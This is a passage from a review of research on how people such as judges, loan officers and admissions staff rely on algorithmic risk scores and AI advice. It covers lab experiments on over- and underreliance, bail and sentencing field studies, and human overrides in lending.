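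This result may not show complementarity, because the feedback group had also practised on 20 cases with the right answers. Its first answers, given before any advice, were right 78% of the time, and seeing the advice produced no statistically significant improvement. The measure of underreliance also ignores first answers, so people who start out more accurate score better on it even if they treat advice the same way. On a stricter measure that counts only cases where the person and the tool initially disagreed, the two groups did not differ significantly. The experiment's best-supported finding is that practice with answers improves people's own judgment.

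Practice of this kind takes a single session, so it uses less time than adding a step to every file. But it needs cases with known outcomes, and outcomes are usually missing for people who were turned down (the selective labels problem). Reviewers would therefore learn nothing from it about the people they tend to turn down.

### Correcting the model's figures

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correcting a model's stated confidence changes what people do, as it would if they acted on probabilities the way a statistician would. In the study, 150 people used a rain forecast to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity, and 175 played loan officers. Each person judged 20 cases using one of several versions of the forecasts.

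Correction cut the average error in the model's probabilities from about nine percentage points to below one for rain, and from about six to below one for loans. People's decisions tracked the corrected probabilities about as closely as the uncorrected ones, and their trust ratings did not change either. The original errors were fairly small, so this doesn't show that people would ignore the correction of a badly overconfident model.

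Another adjustment did make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely. *Prospect theory*, a psychological account of choice under risk, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues therefore exaggerated the calibrated figures to offset this, so a true 80% might appear as 90%. They measured the correlation between the forecasts and people's decisions, which rises when people follow a model more closely, even if its forecasts are wrong.

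The adjustment would be risky for a lender. The formula would turn the car-loan applicant's 17% default risk into about 10%, which is below the 15% cut-off. An officer who compared the displayed number with the written policy would approve loans that the lender meant to refuse. Exaggeration can still improve results on average, as Nizri and colleagues note in discussing an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which overstated confidence made people more accurate. If people use a good tool too little, exaggerating its confidence makes them rely on it more, and equally so when the tool is wrong.

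### Learning to discount misleading figures

People might not need accurate confidence figures if they can learn from experience to correct for inaccurate ones. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 participants watched an animation of coloured dots. They saw an AI's claim about which colour was most common, with a confidence figure, and judged whether the claim was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. After each of 50 rounds, participants learnt whether they had judged correctly.

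| AI's stated confidence | Right judgments, rounds 1–10 | Right judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learnt to correct for a tool whose confidence figures were always too high or always too low. Many struggled when the figures were reversed. In the group shown reversed figures, 44% were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

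Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that separates two parts of a person's trust. If *c* is the confidence the AI states and *v* is the chance the person gives it of being right, then:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general level of trust and *w* is how much weight they give the AI's stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. At the start *b* was about 0.6, so people gave the AI roughly a 65% chance of being right when it claimed 50%. In the group with the overconfident AI, *b* fell to −1.9, so people gave it about a 13% chance when it claimed 50%. The people who never worked out that the figures were reversed ended with a *w* near zero, which means they had stopped using the AI's confidence as information.

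Green and Chen found that showing outcomes after every case made people's risk estimates worse. Their result probably differs from that of the dots experiment because of how much people could learn from each outcome. With the dots, people only had to find a cut-off between right and wrong answers, and someone who knew the pattern could judge 97% of rounds correctly. One defendant's outcome reveals far less about whether a 30% estimate was right. The dots experiment also took a median of nine minutes, while a judge may wait months for a single outcome.

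### Two scores for the same applicant

A confidence figure also doesn't show whether an equally accurate model would give the same person a quite different score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences affect real decisions at a selective US university. Admissions officers reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10 based on its predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two models from slightly different years of data and showed officers a score from one of them, chosen at random. Officers saw no warning that another model might give a different score.

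The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Among these applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the probability of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would still mean roughly a quarter more admissions.

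Online workers, by contrast, carried at least a third of the artificial difference in the altered COMPAS scores into their own ratings. The admissions officers were experienced, had essays and recommendation letters to read, and knew the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no recommendation attached. It is unclear from the experiment whether they gave the score little weight or ignored modest differences in it. If they mostly ignored it, they avoided its errors but also gained little when it was right. The result would then reflect low reliance on the score in general, with no sign that anyone was catching mistakes.

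### Answering first

The simplest change to the process is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the score. This design gave the best estimates in Green and Chen's comparison. It does not seem to work by making people distrust the tool, since participants in Fogliato and colleagues' study ended up closer to the tool's estimate when they answered first.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion is weak protection against bad advice, however. In Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), *Engaging with AI*, 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned the right answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they stayed wrong in 281 of 481 cases (58%). Their accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, although the AI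 was right in 77.5% of cases.

Chen and colleagues then gave each participant one of six aids, such as a chart or reflective questions, with 18 people per aid. The paper's summary and detailed results differ on which aids improved accuracy, but both list confidence figures among them. Everyone was by then answering the same question for the third time, so this is weak evidence against Zhang and colleagues' finding.

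Reviewers who answer first must judge every file in full, including the many where they would have agreed with the tool anyway. If the office bought the tool to save time, this may cancel much of the saving. But the office also gets a record of what its reviewers thought before they saw the score, which it needs to measure overreliance.

### Pauses and counter-arguments

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested *cognitive forcing functions*, design features that make people think before they can accept a suggestion. They recruited 200 online workers, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. The forcing functions reduced overreliance significantly more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. People tended to like a design less when it helped them perform better, and those who enjoy demanding mental work got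 most of the benefit. An office that chooses software by asking staff what they prefer could well end up with the version that helps them catch the fewest errors.

People who accept fewer bad suggestions could also accept fewer good ones. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured both in *Adjust for Trust*. They gave laypeople science questions and doctors written descriptions of patients. After each of 30 problems, they revealed the right answer and asked participants to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Trust carried over into the next problem. When doctors disagreed with an incorrect AI diagnosis, they accepted it anyway 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI's diagnosis was correct, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

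The researchers then intervened only when trust was very high or very low. On the science questions, people who reported trust above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before giving their own. This reduced overreliance. It also reduced the sum of overreliance and underreliance, so people were not simply rejecting more advice. For people with low trust, a ten-second delay before the answer appeared, with a message that the AI was thinking, did not help. Extra time seems to be useful once people have an answer to evaluate.

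*Counter-explanations*, which give reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, had similar effects. When they appeared only at moments of high trust, they cut overreliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy in disagreements with the AI at those moments by 8% to 20%. They helped less when shown every time, and if the AI was overconfident, trusting users did worse with them than with no explanation. This fits the experiment in which a standing warning about racial bias, of the kind *Loomis* requires, made no clear difference, possibly because people stop reading a caution that appears on every file.

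These results are among the most encouraging in this literature, but they have weaknesses. Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. The main comparisons cover moments when participants reported high trust, and the intervention may have changed who reached that level and when. The method also depends on learning the right answer straight after each problem and on asking people about their trust every time. The researchers could not infer trust accurately enough from behaviour alone.

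A ten-second pause on every file would add only about 17 minutes to the day of a loan officer who handles 100 files. But all of Zhang and colleagues' participants also had to wait ten seconds before they could submit a prediction, and they still did no better than the tool. A pause gives people time to use what they know, and those participants knew very little that wasn't already reflected in the model's predictions.

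### A second reviewer

An office could also have two people review each case. Suppose a tool is wrong in 25 of 100 cases, and each reviewer working alone objects to 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the average results are:

| Rule for overturning the tool | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
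| One reviewer objects | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Either of two reviewers objects | 16 | 14.25 | 1.75 |
| Both of two reviewers object | 4 | 0.75 | 3.25 |

Letting either reviewer overturn the tool catches the most errors, but only by reducing reliance on the tool even when it is right, and accuracy ends up lower than with a single reviewer. Requiring both reviewers to object gives the best accuracy but misses 21 of the 25 errors. Either rule doubles the staff time, not counting any time spent discussing cases.

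These figures are too optimistic because real reviewers' mistakes are not independent. In Dressel and Farid's experiment, pooling the answers of the 20 people who judged each defendant raised accuracy only from 62% to 67%. If each person had independently had a 62% chance of being right about every defendant, the majority would have been right about 86% of the time. The participants saw the same few facts and tended to misjudge the same people. They were not shown a score, and two reviewers who see the same score as well as the same file would probably share more mistakes.

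## What do judges do with risk scores in court?

To measure how scores change decisions in real courts, researchers have withheld the score in a random half of cases, compared judges who hear similar defendants, compared defendants just above and just below a tool's cut-off, and studied what happened when a state changed its rules. Nearly all of this work comes from the United States.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

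*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested whether seeing the PSA's scores and the county's recommendation changes a judge's decisions. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and the judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the number was even. In every case she had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes told her about the defendant's job, family and time in the county.

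The first year of the trial produced 1,891 cases. The researchers could work out the recommendation even when the judge had not seen it, so Ben-Michael and colleagues were able to compare it with her decisions in both groups:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
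| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The printout raised the judge's agreement with the tool by only 5.6 percentage points, to three-quarters of cases (right-hand column). When the tool recommended cash bail, she imposed it in 52% of cases with the printout and 43% without. When it recommended a signature bond, she imposed cash bail in 11% of cases with the printout and 15% without. These shifts cancelled out, so about a quarter of defendants in each group got cash bail.

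To find out whether the decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as an error if the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond, and a signature bond as an error if the defendant misbehaved. Selective labels hide errors of the first kind. But because chance decided who got a printout, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would misbehave. That unknown share drops out when one group is compared with the other:

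change in false positives = change in share given cash bail + change in share who got a signature bond and misbehaved

Suppose the judge gives cash bail to 25 of every 100 defendants in both groups, but the number who get a signature bond and then misbehave falls from 22 to 20. The other two who would have misbehaved must have got cash bail instead, so two fewer people got it needlessly.

The printout made no statistically significant difference to false positives, false negatives or total errors, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. But the trial was probably too small to show whether the printout affected errors. If the printout only moved decisions towards the recommendation, it changed 5.6% of them, so it could have reduced the error rate by at most 5.6 points. A rough calculation from the raw counts gives a margin of error of about seven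 points either way for new arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the facts of each case and call their estimates relatively precise, but warn that these are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases. The same judge also decided cases with and without the printout. She may have learnt from the printouts what the tool looks for and applied it when she had none, which would make the tool's effect look smaller.

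The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the court had adopted every recommendation. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, far more often than the judge imposed it, and following it would have imposed bail needlessly on many more people. For new violent arrests, it would also have led to more errors in total. Llama 3, an open-source language model given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge. The best combination the researchers found was to follow the tool only when all its scores were high.

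### Comparing a judge and a tool at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's own tool scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining everyone who scored 6, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

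Overrides test whether a judge predicts better than the tool only if she disagrees with it about who is dangerous, not if she simply wants to release more people. The researchers therefore asked how the tool would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as she did:

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among people she released − misconduct rate if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release

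Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and 14 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. The researchers rank the same 100 people by risk score and pick the 80 with the lowest scores. If 12 of those 80 would have committed misconduct (15%), the judge's discretion has added 2.5 percentage points to the misconduct rate. A judge who released the 90 people with the lowest scores would have added nothing by this measure, even though she had overridden many recommendations to detain.

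The tool's 80 include some people whom the judge detained, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers used the fact that judges differ in leniency and are assigned to defendants more or less by chance. For the group of defendants at or below a given risk score, they plotted the share each judge released against the misconduct rate among those releases. They drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had gone free. Repeating this at other scores gave the tool's expected misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

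By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the abstract of the journal version.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. The average misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, but the estimated rate if everybody had been released was only 14.7%. Taken literally, this means that judges tended to detain people who were safer than average. This finding is much less certain than the comparison with the tool, because the margin of error around the 69% runs from about 41% to 97%, and the one around the 14.7% includes 15.9%.

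All of these results depend on extending the line. Without any assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%. But the line does not have to extend far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any behaviour beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The result was similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, so the judges were not simply focusing on the most serious misconduct.

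### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. The "better" group is loosely defined, and includes every judge who was less than 90% likely to be worse than the tool. To compare how the two groups used recorded facts, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone. The two models performed almost equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs. The groups therefore probably differed in how they used private information beyond the recorded facts.

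The researchers could see much of that information, because judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted much. They paid less attention to staff warnings, for example that a defendant had threatened someone, even though these did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances when setting money bail, and less weight to race.

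The weaker judges also reacted more strongly after handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Another judge had usually released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Even so, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

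The better judges set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with the victim. Supervision and treatment may themselves prevent misconduct, so some of these judges' advantage could come from how they handled people after release rather than from better predictions about whom to release.

A court would struggle to use these findings to let only the better judges override risk scores. Judges' performance was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the first and second halves of their cases after correction for noise, but most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rely on. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree did not predict who would do well. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

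Public scrutiny does not seem to help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow the tool's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### How the two bail studies can both be right

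In Wisconsin, a judge made fewer errors than the tool would have made. In the mid-Atlantic city, nine in ten judges predicted worse than the tool. The two comparisons use different cut-offs, and this alone can reverse the result. Suppose 18 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released:

| | Detained | Detained needlessly | Released and misbehaved | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool at its own cut-off | 40 | 28 | 6 of 60 (10%) | 34 |
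| Judge | 20 | 14 | 12 of 80 (15%) | 26 |
| Tool detaining as few people as the judge | 20 | 12 | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 22 |

The judge makes fewer errors than the tool at its own cut-off, because she detains half as many people and most defendants would have behaved if released. But when the tool detains as few people as she does, it selects them more accurately. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the first two rows, and Angelova and colleagues the last two. The Wisconsin result could therefore reflect a cut-off that is too strict, in which case the county could change its formula and keep the PSA's scores.

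The hearings differed as well. The Wisconsin judge read a police officer's account and could hear from both lawyers. In the mid-Atlantic city, hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and defendants appeared by video, typically after the judge had made up her mind, so she had less chance to learn anything useful that was not in the report. The Wisconsin trial also covered only one judge's decisions, and she or he may simply have been good at making them.

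Neither study shows that giving judges a risk score makes their decisions worse. The mid-Atlantic judges all had the tool, so the data do not show how well they would have decided without it.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in 1994, which lengthened prison stays for violent offenders. According to *Assessing Risk*, the state adopted risk assessment to free up prison space by sending fewer nonviolent offenders there. In the early 2000s, its courts began receiving risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Those who scored below a cut-off were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. *Judging Risk* reports that 46% of the people who qualified for the assessment in 2016 scored as low risk.

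*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines how judges used a tool that recommends some defendants for alternatives to incarceration. Defendants one point apart in risk are nearly alike, but they get different recommendations if the cut-off falls between them, so comparing their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. The 2019 working paper estimates that defendants just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still gave an alternative to fewer than half of the defendants the tool recommended for one.

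The tool was supposed to reduce incarceration without increasing crime. Stevenson and Doleac compared how outcomes changed after its introduction for people who qualified for a score and for people who did not. They detected no fall in incarceration and no gain in public safety. In the online appendix, they estimate that the share of people convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, from about 19%. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.8, which rules out all but a tiny improvement. In the working paper, they also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, but this finding is not in the abstract of the published article.

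The result was disappointing partly because the scores were not very informative, with an AUC of 0.58. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model that used many more facts, including race, but its AUC was only 0.59. Everyone in this group had committed a fairly minor, nonviolent felony, so they were harder to tell apart than a mixture of all offenders would be.

Judges also had a goal that conflicted with the risk scores, which was to be lenient with young defendants. The tool gave young people higher scores because they reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The appendix compares people with the same risk score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, and adjusts for differences between judges. Young defendants' sentences were about 23% shorter than those of older defendants. Introducing the tool still raised young defendants'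 chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants. The working paper estimates that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

Following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall because the judges, though lenient towards the young, also sent many older, low-risk people to jail against the tool's advice.

In the same comparison, Black defendants' sentences were about an eighth longer than those of other defendants with the same score and guidelines sentence. The tool did not measurably change racial disparities statewide, but they grew in the courts where judges responded to it most. Black defendants had higher scores there, and judges were more likely to make an exception for a white defendant with a high score than for a Black defendant with the same score.

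Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail young defendants, and that earlier research mistook this for bad prediction. That could apply to the mid-Atlantic study, where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may still have cared about other things. To check, Angelova and colleagues grouped defendants by age, race, education and seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool. Leniency toward young defendants would explain some bad releases, but not why judges also did badly when choosing among people of similar age.

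### Changing the recommendation but not the score

A printout like Dane County's contains both a prediction and a recommendation, so it is hard to tell which one the judge responded to. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines a case where only the recommendation was new. Kentucky already had a tool that added up points and classed defendants as low risk (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). A court officer would describe the case to a judge over the phone and could mention this risk level. In June 2011, a new law kept the points and levels the same but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation just by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

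Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. The recommendation might not explain all of this increase, because the law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored.

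To separate the two effects, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Judges' behaviour there suggested that they had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. The recommendation also affected decisions about people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk would have been obvious to any judge.

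If a recommendation tells judges nothing new about risk, why would it change their decisions? Albright's explanation is blame. In a simplified version of the model, a judge requires money bail if:

chance of misconduct × cost to her of a bad release > chance the defendant cannot pay × cost to her of jailing him

Suppose a judge suffers a loss of 1 unit if she jails a defendant and 4 units if she releases one who then commits misconduct. If the defendant has a 50% chance of being unable to pay bail, she will require bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 12.5%. If an official recommendation to release lets her share the blame and halves her loss from misconduct, the threshold rises to 25%, and she releases more people even though her view of their risk has not changed.

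The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, and judges may have followed it because they thought they should defer to lawmakers, or because they did not want to give a reason each time they departed from it. A vendor's software might therefore have less influence than a statute.

Virginia also introduced a risk tool for sex offenders, and its effects give some support to the blame theory. High scores allowed judges to impose longer sentences, while low scores had no formal effect. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) found in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* that sentences rose for sexual assault but fell for rape. In the working paper, they suggest that a low score protected judges from political attack if the person later reoffended. Several judges they interviewed said that wrongly releasing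 someone has worse consequences for them than needlessly locking someone up.

Kentucky also shows that choosing a cut-off can be a major policy decision. Before the law, judges released 32% of defendants without money bail. The new recommendation was to release 90% this way. Albright calculates that the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14 to match what judges were already doing.

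### Judges' reasons for ignoring scores

Interviews suggest that many judges give the scores little thought. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, spoke to 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing tool. Ignoring the tool prevents overreliance on it, but also keeps it from correcting judges' mistakes.

Some judges worry about how relying on a risk score would look. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that scores can misrepresent a defendant's risk in ways that damage the scores' legitimacy, and with it that of the judge who uses them. A judge with this worry has a reason to avoid relying on a score even if it is right in the case before her.

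Other judges may accept the score but lack the means to act on it. *Risk and Resources*, which draws on 24 interviews about Virginia's tool, found that its use depended partly on whether the community had any alternative programmes. If the recommended alternative is drug treatment and the county has none, a judge may send a low-risk offender to jail, which looks the same in the data as any other override.

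Some overrides start with pretrial officers, so the judge may read a recommendation that is already harsher than the tool's. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers could recommend departing from the tool if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) observed officers who do this work and traced their overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures.

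### Do courts rely on scores too much?

The high rate of overrides has encouraged the view that overreliance is a laboratory problem that does not arise in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review of the tools' impact draws on a 2024 meta-analysis by Lawson and colleagues, conclude that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Override rates do vary a great deal, however, depending on what the tool recommends:

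| | Lenient recommendation overridden | Harsh recommendation overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, Dane County (judge saw the recommendation) | 11% | 48% |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Sentencing of nonviolent offenders, Virginia | 57% | 27% |

Bail judges rejected about half of the risk tool's harsh recommendations but little more than a tenth of its lenient ones. *Risk Assessment as Policy* cites figures from Stevenson and Doleac showing that sentencing judges in Virginia instead rejected more than half of the lenient recommendations and about a quarter of the harsh ones. Both groups seem to have had a fairly settled idea of how many people to lock up, and they overrode the tool when its recommendations didn't match.

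But a high override rate does not rule out overreliance. A judge who rejects half of all recommendations to detain could still be wrong to accept many of the others. Accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance if she would have decided correctly on her own, and only the Wisconsin trial offers direct evidence about that. When the tool recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation led the judge to impose it on about eight more defendants in every 100. Only about a quarter of all defendants in the trial were arrested again, so even in this riskier group, several of those eight would probably not have been arrested again if released on a signature bond. In those cases the judge overrelied on the tool, though the effect was small and roughly balanced by cases in which the printout helped.

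Release rates around the cut-offs are further evidence that labels sway judges. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention, even though defendants on either side of the line differed only slightly in risk and judges could see the facts behind the score. In the laboratory, people who saw higher scores also gave higher estimates for the same defendants, so the court results are closer to the experiments than the override rates suggest.

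Judges are also unusually free to disagree with a tool. They have legal authority, job security until at least the next election, and a professional culture that values independence. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers, who decide whether to detain migrants, have much less freedom. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and suggests that a lack of independence may be the reason. Albright describes a study in which ICE's release rate fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release from its tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for the whole fall.

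Spanish officials also reportedly change few scores. Police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner, and Catalan prisons use RisCanvi to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Officials might have reached the same view unaided, so a low rate of changes does not by itself show overreliance. The Wisconsin judge agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. Measuring how much Spanish officials defer to their tools would require recording their own assessments before they see the score, or withholding the score in some cases. Withholding it is hard to justify when a woman's safety may depend on it.

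## What does human review achieve in lending and income assessment?

A judge has to rule on every defendant, whatever the tool recommends. Lenders have people review only some loan applications, because software can decide most of them in seconds and an officer's time costs money. Public agencies that check people's incomes are also under pressure to spend less on staff.

### Automatic decisions and the band in the middle

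Many lenders sort applications into three bands. With invented limits, the lender in the car-loan example could approve everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, refuse everyone above 25%, and send the rest to a loan officer with a recommendation based on its 15% cut-off. The applicant with the 17% score falls in the middle band, so an officer gets to read her bank's letter. If the bank's error had pushed her score to 26%, software would have refused her and nobody would have opened the file. (Under the EU Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, a score that largely determines a refusal can itself count as the decision.)

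The officer can override the recommendation in either direction. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) describe how this works for US mortgages in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* Lenders run most applications through an automated system that recommends approval or refusal, such as the one from Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company. A human underwriter then makes the final decision. She might approve someone the system recommended refusing, because he can explain an old missed payment. She might also refuse someone it recommended approving, because she can't verify his income or the house turns out to be worth less than expected. Many lenders add their own stricter standards, called *overlays*, so some departures from the recommendation are company policy rather than an underwriter's judgment.

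### How a bank checks its overrides

Too many overrides defeat the purpose of a scoring model. In 1997 the OCC, the regulator of US national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found, along with records too poor to show how well the models were working.

To find out whether overrides help, a bank can compare how the loans turned out. Suppose the car-loan lender's officers review 2,000 applications from the middle band in a year:

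| Recommendation | Officer's decision | Applicants | Average predicted risk | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 1,000 | 12% | 120 (12%) |
| Refuse | Approve | 200 | 19% | 28 (14%) |
| Approve | Refuse | 100 | 13% | unknown |
| Refuse | Refuse | 700 | 20% | unknown |

The overridden loans in the second row defaulted more often than the loans approved on the score, 14% against 12%. But these applicants were riskier to begin with. The model predicted that 19% of them would default, so the officers seem to have picked the better ones. The 14% rate is also below the 15% at which the lender starts to lose money. A manager who compared only the two default rates could miss this and conclude that the officers were too lenient.

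Even this conclusion is uncertain, because with 200 loans the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The true rate could be close to 19%, which would mean the officers chose no better than chance.

The officers' refusals, in the third row, are much harder to check than their approvals. Perhaps 25 of those 100 people would have defaulted if the officers had good reasons to refuse them, compared with about 13 if the officers acted on prejudice or a bad mood. Because of selective labels, the bank can't tell which is true. It could approve a random fifth of these applicants anyway and see what happens. That would produce 20 loans a year, with about five defaults if the officers were right and three if they were wrong, so the bank would need many years of results to tell the difference.

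### Letting lenders adjust a model

A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a company that scores businesses for suppliers who let their customers pay later. Its neural network predicts whether each customer will pay on time and recommends a credit line, the most the customer should owe. The average supplier had over 7,000 customers, so it could not study each one closely.

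At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave about half of 428 suppliers, randomly chosen, a slider to adjust the recommended credit line. They were instructed to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation, and neither group knew about the experiment. The experiment doesn't compare people with the model alone, because suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommendation. The amount lent differed from it by 62% on average.

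Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the others did, but they did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit from their safest customers towards customers with lower scores. Over the next two months, the share of their credit that became overdue fell by 13% more than it did for suppliers without the slider, and the chance that a loan would end up with a debt collector also fell more. This suggests that the suppliers had information that the model didn't use, because moving credit to customers with lower scores should otherwise have led to more late payments.

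The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies and private ones with accounts, the slider made no detectable difference to payment. Suppliers seem to have helped when the model had little data on a customer they had dealt with themselves. In one note on file, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. The volunteers in Green and Chen's loan experiment had no such information.

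The slider made payment worse when several suppliers competed for the same customers. Costello and colleagues suggest that suppliers accepted more risk to win business, and orders grew by 68% more in the group with the slider. But the order figures rely partly on customers' projections, and such a large rise is surprising when total credit hardly changed. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), describes the effects as stronger in competitive markets but does not mention worse payment.

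The researchers followed the loans for only two months and did not preregister their comparisons of customer types. One of them sat on the scoring company's advisory board. A supplier hears from its customers every month, whereas the officer handling a car loan has usually never met the applicant.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied loan officers at a financial technology company that lends to small businesses. The officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when they used more *soft information* (facts and impressions that are hard to record as numbers), and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

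### Human and automated underwriting of car loans

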